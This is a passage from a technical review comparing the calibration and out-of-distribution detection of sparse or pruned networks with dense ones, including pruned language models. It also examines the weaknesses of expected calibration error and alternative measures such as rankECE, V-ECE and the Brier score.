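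Arora, Irto and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying lottery tickets under label noise*, studied lottery tickets trained on partly wrong labels. In their main experiments, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, they shuffled the labels of 20% of the training examples. As they pruned a network over many rounds, its test error first rose and then fell, often below that of the full network. For ResNet-18s of different widths on CIFAR-10, the pruned networks with the lowest test error, which they call the best pruned models, had sparsities from 87% to 99.8%. Pruning one network from 10.5 million weights to fewer than 50,000 reduced its test error from 14.6% to 12.8%.

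Arora and colleagues also generated artificial data from two overlapping classes, so that they could compare a network's output directly with the true probability of each class at every point. The full networks were confident even near the boundary between the classes, where their probabilities were off by up to about 0.45. The best pruned models were almost perfectly calibrated. However, small dense networks were about as well calibrated, which suggests that having fewer weights helped, rather than pruning itself. Large networks can fit even the wrong labels in the training data, whereas the best pruned models still made errors on that data.

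On real images, the answer depends on which labels the test uses. Against test labels with the same kind of noise as the training data, the best pruned models were close to calibrated and the full models over-confident. Against the true labels, the pruned models had the higher ECE:

| Dataset and network | Full network: ECE | Best pruned model: ECE |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two-layer network | 0.052 | 0.114 |
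| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.101 | 0.122 |

The pruned models were under-confident on true labels, while the full models were over-confident. Suppose a network always recognises the true class but has learned from data in which a fifth of the labels are wrong. If it is calibrated to those labels, its confidence is 0.80, but its accuracy on true labels is 100%, so its ECE on true labels is 0.20. Under-confidence is often less dangerous than over-confidence. If a clinic refers uncertain scans to a doctor, an under-confident classifier would lead it to refer too many, while an over-confident one would lead it to miss mistakes.

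For the true labels, Arora and colleagues found that ECE rose slightly in the early rounds of pruning and then dropped. It was lowest in networks with high test error, so choosing a ticket by ECE alone would yield an inaccurate one. The dense network's calibration may also affect the ticket, since Venkatesh, Thiagarajan and Thopalli (2020), in *Calibrate and Prune*, report more accurate and better calibrated tickets when they calibrate the dense network first.

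Arora and colleagues discuss one contrary result, an over-confident sparse ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. They attribute it to a paper by Yang and colleagues, though the architecture and dataset match those in the reliability diagrams of Lei and colleagues. They suggest that the results disagree because the other study did not retrain its networks from initialisation or add label noise.

### Language models without attention layers

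Retraining a large language model is expensive, so pruning without retraining is especially attractive. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, tested how such pruning affects calibration. They removed attention layers, which let a model relate each word to others in the text, from five models with four to eight billion weights each: two Llama models, Mistral 7B and two Qwen-3 models.

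They chose attention layers because models can lose several of them without much harm. In earlier work that they cite, removing eight attention layers from Mistral lowered its average accuracy from 70.3% to 69.7%. Removing eight of its MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately, lowered it to 53.4%. The pruning procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on eight passages of web text, each 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) long.
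2. Compare the input and output of every attention layer by cosine similarity, which equals 1 when the two point in the same direction.
3. Remove the layers one at a time, starting with the highest similarity because these layers change their input least, and test the model after each removal.

The eight passages are the pruning data. Papers on language models usually call such a sample "calibration data", but this use of "calibration" is unrelated to calibrated confidence.

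Tropeano and colleagues removed up to 16 attention layers, half of those in Mistral and the Llama models. Most of the weights are outside the attention layers, so the 16 layers hold only about a sixth of all weights in Llama-2 7B.

On ARC Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the ECE developed as follows, with accuracy in brackets:

| Layers removed | Llama-2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama-3 8B | Qwen-3 8B |
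|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.094 (76.3%) | 0.077 (80.9%) | 0.076 (81.5%) | 0.106 (83.5%) |
| 4 | 0.096 (76.0%) | 0.083 (80.4%) | 0.072 (81.6%) | 0.095 (81.1%) |
| 8 | 0.107 (74.2%) | 0.089 (79.8%) | 0.076 (80.6%) | 0.122 (77.8%) |
| 12 | 0.131 (71.5%) | 0.107 (76.1%) | 0.092 (78.1%) | 0.253 (63.2%) |
| 16 | 0.199 (61.4%) | 0.205 (59.2%) | 0.232 (56.4%) | 0.293 (57.6%) |

With eight layers removed, ECE was at most 0.016 higher than in the unpruned model. It rose steeply only when accuracy collapsed. Assuming Mistral was over-confident in every bin, its mean confidence fell only from 88.6% to 79.7% over the 16 removals, while its accuracy fell by almost 22 points. With RigL, the accuracy of the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 also fell faster than its confidence.

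On harder questions, the models were badly calibrated before pruning. The unpruned Mistral answered only 32.6% of OpenBookQA questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.466. Removing eight layers raised the ECE only slightly, to 0.473.

Accuracy was a poor guide to calibration on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Removing 16 layers from Llama-3 lowered its accuracy by only 1.4 points but doubled its ECE from 0.060 to 0.121. Mistral's ECE improved from 0.074 to 0.027 after the removal of 12 layers, even though its accuracy fell from 83.6% to 77.2%.

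The results were least stable where the answers were short, as in sentiment analysis, where a label such as "positive" takes only one or two tokens. Tropeano and colleagues suggest that the confidence then depends on very few token probabilities, so the disturbance from pruning does not average out as it would over a longer answer. Mistral's results on film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes are an example:

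| Layers removed | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy minus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.8% | 0.226 | 63.2% |
| 1 | 77.7% | 0.137 | 64.0% |
| 3 | 73.5% | 0.085 | 65.0% |
| 7 | 84.7% | 0.225 | 62.2% |
| 9 | 75.6% | 0.107 | 64.9% |

A model with 85.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.226 cannot be over-confident in every bin, because its mean confidence would have to exceed 100%. If it is under-confident in every bin, its mean confidence equals accuracy minus ECE, which the last column shows hardly changed. ECE would then have risen and fallen because accuracy did, and the apparent improvement after three removals would be the result of a 12-point loss in accuracy.

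The same effect can make a model look worse by ECE even when its accuracy has improved. On SST-2, another set of film reviews, removing a single layer raised Mistral's accuracy from 68.9% to 79.0% but also raised its ECE from 0.105 to 0.213.

In other cases, confidence changed but accuracy did not. Llama-2 scored 49.1% on SST-2, about the level of guessing, after all but one of the 16 removals, but its ECE at these steps varied between 0.297 and 0.391.

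Pruning also improved calibration in some cases without much loss of accuracy. On TweetEval, where the task is to classify the sentiment of tweets, removing nine layers from Qwen-3 8B cut the ECE from 0.280 to 0.147 and lowered accuracy from 65.6% to 64.2%. Tropeano and colleagues suggest that pruning reduced the model's confidence, bringing it closer to the model's accuracy.

In the study, pruning worsened calibration in 31 of the 40 combinations of five models and eight datasets. It did so in 22 of 24 combinations for the Llama models and Mistral, but in only nine of 16 for the Qwen models. The study used one prompt per dataset. The smallest dataset has just 277 examples, so small changes in ECE on it mean little.

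The study does not cover SparseGPT and Wanda, two common methods that set individual weights of a language model to zero. Tropeano and colleagues leave them to future work and caution that such methods may behave differently from removing whole layers.

### Differences in design

The studies compare as follows:

| Study | Method | Sparsity | ECE relative to the dense network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitra and colleagues | Weight pruning, then fine-tuning | 10–70% | Lower |
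| Mitra and colleagues | Filter or channel pruning, then fine-tuning | 10–70% of the eligible filters or channels | Lower or similar up to 40–50% |
| Sun and colleagues | DPF | 80–95% | Higher |
| Sun and colleagues | Pruning with a prior | 80–95% | Lower |
| Chen and colleagues | Lottery tickets | 20–99% | Lower or similar at suitable sparsities |
| Arora and colleagues | Lottery tickets, noisy training labels | 87–99.8% on CIFAR-10 | Higher on true labels |
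| Tropeano and colleagues | Removal of attention layers, no retraining | Up to 16 attention layers | Higher in 31 of 40 cases |

Sparsity alone cannot explain the conflict, because Sun and colleagues obtained both higher and lower ECE at nearly the same sparsity. Their comparison suggests that the training procedure matters, including how strongly it limits the size of the weights.

Training after pruning probably matters too. The language models were not trained further after their layers were removed, and most of the large increases in their ECE on science questions came with large losses of accuracy. Fine-tuning can recover accuracy, which by itself narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy in an over-confident network. No study in the table compares the same pruned network with and without fine-tuning, so the size of this effect is unknown.

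The original network's calibration also affects whether pruning raises or lowers ECE. As Mistral lost accuracy, its ECE rose on science questions but fell on judging film reviews, where the unpruned model was apparently under-confident.

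## What expected calibration error can and cannot show

Most of the evidence on sparse networks and calibration consists of ECE values, but ECE can improve while a model gets worse. On film reviews, for example, Mistral's ECE improved as its accuracy fell. ECE has several other weaknesses, each of which affects the comparison of sparse and dense networks differently.

### Low ECE without useful confidence

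A classifier that guesses at random among ten equally common classes, always with a confidence of 0.1, is right 10% of the time, so its ECE is zero. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives an example with unequal classes. In a set of seven cats, two dogs and a toad, a model that always predicts "cat" with a confidence of 0.7 also has an ECE of zero.

Reporting accuracy alongside ECE exposes both of these classifiers, but not an accurate network that assigns the same confidence to every input. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, built such a network from a Vision Transformer trained on ImageNet. They estimated its accuracy on 10,000 images and used that number as the confidence for every prediction on 40,000 others. The predicted classes did not change, so accuracy stayed at 85.14%. ECE fell from 9.42% to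 0.18%, compared with 2.59% after temperature scaling. Yet the new confidence is useless for choosing which images a person should check, because it is the same for all of them.

In their main results on sparse training, Lei and colleagues report only accuracy and ECE. We cannot tell from these two measures why the Wide-ResNet's ECE was so low at 99% sparsity. Its confidence may have been higher for easy images than for hard ones, or it may have hardly varied. A high ECE is easier to interpret because, as *JUCAL* (2026) points out, very high values indicate that the confidence is inaccurate.

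### Errors that cancel

Suppose a network has a confidence of 0.9 on two equally large groups of images. It classifies all of the first group correctly and 80% of the second. Accuracy over both groups is 90%, so the bin shows no gap between confidence and accuracy. If the second group consists of scans from one hospital, doctors there will see twice as many errors as the confidence suggests.

A better estimator would not reveal the problem, because this network is perfectly calibrated by definition. Among all inputs given the same confidence, average accuracy equals that confidence. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) says that all average measures of calibration have this drawback. Finding the problem requires computing the error separately for each group.

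Errors can also cancel because a bin mixes different confidences. For example, the bin from 0.8 to 0.9 might hold two groups of equal size, one with a confidence of 0.82 and an accuracy of 0.92, the other with a confidence of 0.88 and an accuracy of 0.78. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the gap is zero, though each group is off by 0.10. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, construct a more extreme case, in which accuracy swings back and forth 25 times between 0.2 above and 0.2 below the confidence. The true mean squared gap is 0.04, but ten bins give at most 0.016. Real classifiers rarely behave this way, and narrower bins would reveal the gaps in both examples.

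### Bins and sample size

Narrower bins cause a different error because they hold fewer predictions. Suppose a perfectly calibrated network makes 25 predictions with a confidence of 0.8. On average 20 of them are correct, but a given sample may have 18 or 22. Because the formula takes the absolute value, deviations in either direction add to the ECE. The measured gap in this bin therefore averages about 0.06, even though the true gap is zero. With 2,500 predictions it would average about 0.006.

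Using many bins pushes ECE up, while using few lets errors within a bin cancel. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the least biased number of bins changes with sample size. In the simulations of *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025), the bias was worse for better calibrated models, which makes improvements in calibration hard to measure.

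How much chance affects ECE depends on the study. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, and the mean confidence of the sparse ResNet-50 was about 98%. If nearly all predictions fall into one bin, chance adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the gap between confidence and accuracy, too little to explain the trends with RigL. In the smallest language dataset of Tropeano and colleagues, however, ten bins would hold only about 28 examples each, and chance alone could produce an ECE of several percentage points.

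Expected calibration error also depends on where the bins are placed. Equal-width bins work poorly for over-confident networks because most predictions fall into the highest few bins, which then determine the result. After temperature scaling, Chidambaram and Ge's Vision Transformer had a calibration error of 2.59% with equal-width bins and 5.46% with adaptive bins.

No estimator avoids these problems in every case. Confidence is continuous, so few values occur twice in a test set, and the accuracy at an exact value can be estimated only if it is close to the accuracy at nearby values. Chatterjee and Barber show that for any estimator of the mean squared gap between confidence and accuracy, and any sample size, there are cases in which the average estimate is wrong by about 0.125 or more.

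### The probabilities of the other classes

ECE uses only the largest of the probabilities a network assigns to each input. Suppose a network gives three diagnoses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and 60%, 10% and 30% of such patients turn out to have them. The ECE is zero, but the third diagnosis is three times as common as its probability suggests. A doctor who ruled out the first diagnosis and relied on these probabilities would investigate the second next, although the third is more likely.

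This weakness matters little when a system uses only the predicted class and its confidence. It matters more when there are many classes and people want a list of likely answers, as they often do. Pruning could distort the lower-ranked probabilities without changing ECE.

### The link to the error rate

ECE also depends on accuracy. For a network that is over-confident in every bin, it equals mean confidence minus accuracy or, with "doubt" for one minus the confidence,

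$$\text{ECE} = \text{error rate} - \text{mean doubt}.$$

If a network is over-confident in every bin, its expected calibration error (ECE) equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy, so its ECE cannot exceed its error rate. A network with 95% accuracy that is always completely confident has an ECE of 0.05. Another over-confident network, with 80% accuracy and a mean confidence of 0.90, has an ECE of 0.10. The second network's ECE is worse, even though its confidence implies half of its actual error rate and the first network's confidence implies no errors.

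Dividing ECE by the error rate gives the share of errors that mean doubt does not account for. In the example, the ratio is 1 for the first network and 0.5 for the second. For RigL on CIFAR-10, the accuracies and ECE values of Lei and colleagues give the following figures, assuming over-confidence in every bin:

| Sparsity | ResNet-50: error rate | Mean doubt | ECE / error rate | Wide-ResNet-22-2: error rate | Mean doubt | ECE / error rate |
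|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.98% | 1.75% | 0.71 | 6.88% | 3.69% | 0.46 |
| 90% | 6.16% | 1.75% | 0.72 | 7.74% | 5.02% | 0.35 |
| 95% | 6.81% | 1.77% | 0.74 | 8.98% | 6.63% | 0.26 |
| 99% | 8.69% | 2.98% | 0.66 | 16.18% | 14.68% | 0.09 |

The ratio for the ResNet-50 changed little. If the ratio had stayed constant between 80% and 95% sparsity, the additional errors would have produced almost three quarters of the rise in ECE. At 99% sparsity, ECE was highest but the ratio was lowest. The Wide-ResNet's ratio fell steeply.

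Much of the rise in the ResNet-50's ECE thus accompanies a rise in errors. The larger gap between confidence and accuracy is still a problem for anyone who relies on the network's confidence. A well-calibrated network would become less confident as it made more mistakes, but the ResNet-50's confidence hardly fell up to 95% sparsity.

The ratio also cannot show whether the sparse networks are worse than a dense one, because the tables do not give the dense ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its ECE was 0.0381, so the ratio would be 0.76 if its accuracy was 95%, higher than for any of the sparse versions, but 0.64 if its accuracy was 94%, lower than for all of them.

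The assumption that every bin is over-confident is doubtful for the Wide-ResNet at 99% sparsity, because a network with an ECE of 0.015 could easily have some under-confident bins. This makes little difference, because mean doubt (one minus mean confidence) must still be within 1.5 percentage points of the error rate.

A network's average confidence can match its accuracy even if it is no less confident when it is wrong than when it is right. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel, 2019) proves that ECE is at least as large as the difference between two products: the mean confidence on wrong predictions times the error rate, and the mean doubt (one minus confidence) on correct predictions times the accuracy. This difference can be zero for two very different networks with 80% accuracy. If one has a confidence of 0.8 on every prediction, both products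 are 0.16. If the other averages 0.9 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong, both are 0.08. Only the second network's confidence helps to find its errors.

Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, observed both patterns in dense networks. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-5m, which contains several million synthetic images that resemble CIFAR-10. Networks trained for 100 epochs on the same 10,000 images or fewer fitted them almost perfectly, and by the end their ECE on test images was close to their test error. When every training image was new, ECE stayed at or below about 0.05 over a wide range of error rates.

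By analogy, the ResNet-50 may still have fitted nearly all its training images at 95% sparsity, while the smaller Wide-ResNet could not. Measuring each sparse network's training accuracy would test this. The analogy is loose, because Carrell and colleagues made fitting harder by adding data rather than removing weights.

### Other estimators of calibration error

Several estimators correct individual weaknesses of ECE. One uses equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of predictions, so a network whose confidences are mostly near 1 gets many narrow bins there. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* found that equal-mass bins generally give less biased estimates than equal-width bins.

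Class-wise ECE measures the gap for the probability of every class and averages the results, which would expose the misleading diagnoses above. With many classes, though, most probabilities are close to zero and dilute the average. Thresholded adaptive calibration error (TACE) therefore drops probabilities below a threshold and sorts the rest into equal-mass bins. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, tested TACE with a VGG network on CIFAR-100 and found that their ranking of methods depended on the threshold and the number of bins.

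Debiased estimators subtract the part of the squared gap that chance would produce. In the bin of 25 predictions at confidence 0.8, the squared gap of a calibrated network averages 0.8 × 0.2 / 25 = 0.0064, so the estimator subtracts about that much. This correction does not work for the absolute gaps in ECE.

ECE can change abruptly when a small change in confidence, such as from 0.799 to 0.801, moves a prediction into another bin. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists this discontinuity among ECE's disadvantages. Smooth estimators avoid it by comparing confidence and accuracy over neighbouring predictions, giving closer ones more weight. The user or an automatic rule must still choose the neighbourhood's width.

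Chatterjee and Barber's rankECE has no such setting. It sorts the n predictions by confidence and gives each a residual r, which is one minus the confidence for a correct prediction and minus the confidence for a wrong one. It then multiplies each residual by the next:

$$\text{rankECE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} r_i\, r_{i+1}.$$

In a calibrated network, the residuals average zero at every confidence level, and so do the products of neighbouring residuals. If confidence is 0.2 too high everywhere, the residuals average −0.2 and the products average 0.04, which is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The expected value of rankECE is never higher than the true mean squared gap. In tests with four sentiment classifiers on Amazon reviews, rankECE was more accurate than binned estimates, whose quality depended on the number of bins.

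Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, estimate calibration error by trying to correct it:

1. Split the test data into five parts.
2. On four parts, train a second model to turn the network's probabilities into better calibrated ones.
3. On the fifth part, measure how much the correction reduces a suitable loss.
4. Repeat this with each part in turn and average the five results.

A perfect correction would reduce the loss by exactly the calibration error, but a real one reduces it by less, so V-ECE underestimates the calibration error on average. V-ECE can also estimate over-confidence and under-confidence separately.

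Berta and colleagues compared 17 estimators of calibration error on 176 two-class classifiers of tabular data. They generated new labels from known probabilities, so they knew the true calibration error, which had a median of only 0.012. Most estimators that use the same data for fitting and evaluation, such as binned ECE, overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of the trials. The V-ECE variants overestimated it in 13% to 34%.

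Yet these in-sample estimators were better at ranking the eight models for each dataset by absolute calibration error. Biased estimates can still rank models correctly if the bias is similar for all of them. Ordinary ECE may therefore be more useful for comparing a sparse network with a dense one on a large test set than its bias suggests. The benchmark contains no pruned image classifiers, so this remains to be tested.

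### Log-likelihood and the Brier score

None of these estimators penalises a network for giving every input the same confidence, but the negative log-likelihood and the Brier score do. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome (1 for the true class and 0 for the others), summed over classes and averaged over inputs. Both scores are proper, meaning that no forecast does better on average than the true probabilities.

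The random guesser with ten classes and a network with 95% accuracy and a constant confidence of 0.95 both have an ECE of zero, but their proper scores differ. The guesser has a negative log-likelihood of 2.30 and a Brier score of 0.90, while the network scores 0.31 and 0.10 if it spreads the remaining probability evenly (lower is better). For Chidambaram and Ge's Vision Transformer, the constant confidence that nearly eliminated ECE raised the negative log-likelihood from 0.65 to 1.45 and the Brier score from 0.227 to 0.275. They advise researchers always to report a proper score with a calibration error.

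The Brier score also splits into two parts. Consider only whether the predicted class is correct, and let all predictions in a bin share the same confidence. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2 + \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\text{acc}(B_m)\bigl(1-\text{acc}(B_m)\bigr).$$

The first sum measures calibration. The second is small when predictions are almost always right in some bins and almost always wrong in others, so it measures how well confidence separates correct from incorrect predictions.

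In the first example of ECE, sixty predictions had a confidence of 0.95 and 85% of them were correct, while forty had a confidence of 0.65 and 60% were correct. For these 100 predictions, the two sums are 0.0070 and 0.1725, which gives a Brier score of 0.1795. If every prediction instead had a confidence of 0.75, the overall accuracy, ECE would fall from 0.08 to zero. The first sum would also fall to zero, but the second would rise to 0.1875. The Brier score would therefore get worse, because the confidence would no longer distinguish the two groups.

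Proper scores are a poor substitute for calibration error when networks differ in accuracy. Ashukha and colleagues found a correlation of more than 0.86 between log-likelihood and accuracy, so a sparse network that loses accuracy tends to have a worse log-likelihood however its calibration changes. The sparse networks of Sun and colleagues lost accuracy and had worse log-likelihoods. Separating the calibration part of the score from the rest helps, but estimating that part requires bins or one of their replacements.

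### Comparison after temperature scaling

Two networks can differ in calibration only because the logits of one are too large. Ashukha and colleagues argue that researchers should compare log-likelihoods only after giving each network its best temperature. In their experiments with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, averaging predictions over altered copies of each test image seemed to make an ensemble worse until they applied temperature scaling, after which it made the ensemble better.

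Many image datasets have no separate validation set for fitting the temperature. Ashukha and colleagues therefore split the test set into two random halves, fit the temperature on each half and evaluate it on the other. They repeat this with five random splits and average the results.

Comparing ECE before and after temperature scaling helps show how serious a difference between a sparse and a dense network is. Suppose the sparse network has an ECE of 0.05 and the dense one 0.03, but both have 0.01 after scaling. Sparsity then affected calibration mainly by changing the overall scale of the logits, which a single temperature can correct. A difference that remains after scaling is harder to fix. The unscaled ECE still matters if the network is deployed without temperature scaling.

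### What a fair comparison must report

Apart from matching the training of sparse and dense networks and repeating it with several random seeds, a study of their calibration should report the following for each:

- Accuracy, mean confidence and ECE from the same runs. These show the direction of the average gap and the ratio of ECE to the error rate.
- The size of the test set, the number and type of bins, and the result of a second estimator, such as equal-mass ECE or rankECE. It also helps to know how much ECE chance alone would produce. Researchers can find out by repeatedly drawing "correct" or "wrong" at random according to the network's own confidences and computing ECE for these simulated outcomes.
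- Negative log-likelihood and Brier score, before and after temperature scaling, with a temperature fitted separately to each network. The temperature itself is worth reporting, since a value above one usually indicates over-confidence.
- Accuracy after rejecting the same share of the least confident predictions. Ashukha and colleagues prefer this to an AUROC for detecting a network's own errors, because each network makes different errors and the AUROCs would refer to different tasks.

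Kim compares sparse networks with dense ones using metrics that include ECE, negative log-likelihood and the Brier score. Most of these metrics are averages, which do not show how many predictions cross the confidence threshold that a particular system uses.

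## Recognising unknown inputs with a sparse network

Lei and colleagues (2024) conclude that sparse training makes a network worse at detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, while most studies of pruned networks report equal or better detection. The measurements conflict less than these conclusions, because at 80% and 90% sparsity the networks in the 2024 paper detected unknown images about as well as published dense networks.

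### Sparse training against published dense results

Lei and colleagues trained ResNet-18 classifiers with RigL and SET on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with three runs per setting. In a chart comparing them with dense training, the sparse networks have a lower AUROC on both datasets. Most of the paper's tables compare RigL and SET with MOON, the authors' own training method, rather than with a dense network.

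An appendix does give dense results for CIFAR-10. They come from the OpenOOD benchmark, not from networks trained for the study. The near-OOD images are from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far-OOD images show handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), textures and scenes (Places365). With the confidence itself (MSP) as the score, the averages were:

| Measure | Dense (published) | RigL, 80% sparsity | 90% | 95% | 99% |
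|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-OOD AUROC | 86.87% | 88.17% | 88.45% | 86.67% | 81.84% |
| Far-OOD AUROC | 89.64% | 90.88% | 90.03% | 88.19% | 84.49% |
| Near-OOD FPR-95 | 61.35% | 61.34% | 62.62% | 68.67% | 75.53% |
| Far-OOD FPR-95 | 57.00% | 55.20% | 60.34% | 64.28% | 71.56% |

At 80% sparsity, RigL matches or beats the dense network on all four measures. At 90% its AUROC is still higher, though its FPR-95 is somewhat worse. At 95% the two measures give different impressions: near-OOD AUROC is almost unchanged, but FPR-95 is about seven points worse for both kinds of unknown image. At 99% detection is clearly worse on every measure. (The paper does not specify which class counts as positive for FPR-95, but lower is better either way.)

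The comparison also depends on the dense baseline. OpenOOD v1.5 reports higher dense AUROC values, 88.03% on near-OOD and 90.73% on far-OOD images. RigL matches these values at 80% sparsity, but at 95% it is 1.4 points lower on near-OOD and 2.5 points lower on far-OOD images. The two published baselines differ by more than a point, as much as most of the differences in AUROC up to 95% sparsity.

SET produced a similar pattern. Its near-OOD AUROC was 88.09% at 80% sparsity, 87.32% at 95% and 82.10% at 99%.

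The averages also hide opposite trends across datasets. As sparsity increased from 80% to 95%, RigL's AUROC fell from 91.81% to 86.09% on house numbers but rose from 92.92% to 93.74% on handwritten digits. A study that used only one of these datasets could have reported harm or no harm, depending on the dataset.

### Better calibration with worse detection

When sparsity increased from 95% to 99%, SET's ECE on CIFAR-10 improved from 0.035 to 0.025, but its accuracy fell by five points. Its FPR-95 against CIFAR-100 images worsened from 67.62% to 74.98%. FPR-95 rose for all six sets of unknown images, with increases ranging from 2 points for handwritten digits to almost 9 for scenes. Choosing between these two networks by ECE would therefore mean picking the one that is worse at both classification and detection.

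The two measures can diverge because ECE is computed only on known images. If SET's networks were over-confident in every bin, their mean confidence on known images fell from about 96.1% to 90.1%. This drop improved calibration, but it also brings the confidence on known images closer to that on unknown images, unless the latter falls too.

*Sparse Uncertainty Representation in Deep Learning with Inducing Weights* (2021) provides a second example, in which calibration and OOD detection each worsened without the other. It reports results for a pruned Bayesian ResNet-50, which learns a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. Removing up to 90% of the weights worsened ECE and negative log-likelihood on CIFAR-100 but did not harm OOD detection. Removing 99% lowered accuracy and harmed detection but improved ECE on CIFAR-100.

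### Lost accuracy and the choice of score

Some of the loss in detection follows from lost accuracy alone. Networks tend to be less confident about images they misclassify, so a less accurate network has more known images that look unknown. If a is the accuracy, AUROC splits exactly into two parts:

$$\text{AUROC} = a\,A_{\text{right}} + (1-a)\,A_{\text{wrong}}.$$

Here A_right is the AUROC calculated with only the correctly classified known images, and A_wrong is the AUROC with only the misclassified ones. Lei and colleagues do not report either value, but we can estimate A_right roughly if we assume that misclassified images score just like unknown ones, so that A_wrong is 50%. For SET at 80% sparsity, with an accuracy of 94.03% and a near-OOD AUROC of 88.09%, A_right would then be 90.5%.

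If both parts stayed the same at 99% sparsity, the lower accuracy of 87.58% would reduce the AUROC to 85.5%, but the measured value was 82.10%. Lost accuracy would therefore explain 2.6 points of the 6.0-point drop. If A_wrong were only 30%, lost accuracy would explain 4.0 points. Under both assumptions, correctly classified images also became harder to tell apart from unknown ones.

The apparent cost of sparsity also depends on the score. Besides MSP, Lei and colleagues tested the energy score, which is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all logits. Unlike MSP, it changes when every logit grows by the same amount. They also tested ODIN, the method of Liang and colleagues, which applies a temperature and slightly alters the image before taking the largest probability. Set against the published dense results, RigL's AUROC at 99% sparsity was:

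| Score | Dense: near-OOD | RigL, 99%: near-OOD | Dense: far-OOD | RigL, 99%: far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.87% | 81.84% | 89.64% | 84.49% |
| Energy | 87.36% | 85.33% | 88.86% | 87.73% |
| ODIN | 77.51% | 85.54% | 81.87% | 89.72% |

The 99% sparse network scores about five points lower than the dense one with MSP and one or two points lower with the energy score, but appears to score eight points higher with ODIN. That gain is hard to attribute to sparsity, because the dense network did much worse with ODIN than with plain MSP. ODIN's temperature and the size of the change to the image both need tuning, so different settings may explain part of the gap.

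A nearest-neighbour score compares an input's internal features with those of the training images, without using the softmax, and treats an input far from all of them as unknown. With this score, RigL's far-OOD AUROC hardly changed between 80% and 95% sparsity (92.85% and 92.51%), while with MSP it fell by 2.7 points. Some of the loss with MSP at 95% may therefore arise in the last layer while the features remain useful. Extreme sparsity evidently damages the features too. At 99%, the nearest-neighbour score's far-OOD AUROC dropped to 86.95%, and its near-OOD AUROC was 7.3 points lower than at 80%, a slightly larger fall than with MSP.

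### Pruning that preserves or improves detection

Ayle, Rachwan and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness and Anomaly Detection of Sparse Neural Networks*, tested eight pruning methods on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Some prune before training, some during and some after. Seven of the eight generally kept the dense network's AUROC when MSP was the score and the unknown inputs were house numbers or CIFAR-100 images. The exception was Edge-popup, which learns only a mask and leaves the weights at their random starting values.

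The result did not hold for every dataset. Ayle and colleagues found a much more noticeable drop when they tested a LeNet trained on handwritten digits with unknown inputs from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters.

They also pruned Glow, a generative model that assigns a likelihood to each image. Such models often give unknown images a higher likelihood than known ones. Removing 90% of the weights in every layer largely corrected this when Glow was trained on pictures of clothing and the unknown images were digits. It did not help with more complex images, for example in distinguishing photographs of faces from house numbers.

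The most direct challenge to the claim about sparse training comes from Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Average of Pruning*. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and averaged detection over six sets of unknown images. With MSP, the dense network had an AUROC of 91.63%, and RigL scored higher at all three sparsities:

| Network | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 91.63% | 94.98% |
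| RigL, 60% sparsity | 92.66% | 94.25% |
| RigL, 80% | 92.37% | 93.95% |
| RigL, 90% | 92.51% | 94.08% |

RigL thus improved detection while losing up to a point of accuracy. Cheng and colleagues also average a network's weights over the later part of training, but they do not state whether they did so for RigL, so averaging may account for some of the improvement. In their lottery tickets, averaging added about 0.4 points to detection. Subtracting that amount would still leave RigL ahead of the dense network, but only by 0.4 to 0.7 points.

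The study reports the effects of pruning and averaging on the tickets separately. At a sparsity of about 86%, pruning raised the ResNet-18's AUROC from 91.63% to 92.94%, and averaging raised it further to 93.32%. For a much larger Wide-ResNet, pruning raised the AUROC from 91.24% to 93.43%, and averaging raised it to 93.99%. Most of the gain came from pruning. The total gain was much smaller on ImageNet, where the AUROC of a ResNet-50 at 80% sparsity rose by between 0.3 and 0.7 points with MSP, even with averaging.

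Cheng and colleagues attribute the improvement to a kind of overfitting that test accuracy does not reveal. Late in training, when the dense network made almost no errors on its training data, its test accuracy was still improving but its AUROC fell. Similarly, as networks got wider, accuracy kept rising, but AUROC rose and then fell.

They illustrate the idea with a simple model of two known classes. One feature averages +1 or −1 on known inputs, depending on the class, and 0 on unknown inputs. Another d features are only weakly informative, with averages of +η or −η, and behave the same on known and unknown inputs. The best classifier for the known classes uses all of them:

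$$f(x) = x_1 + \eta \sum_{i=2}^{d+1} x_i.$$

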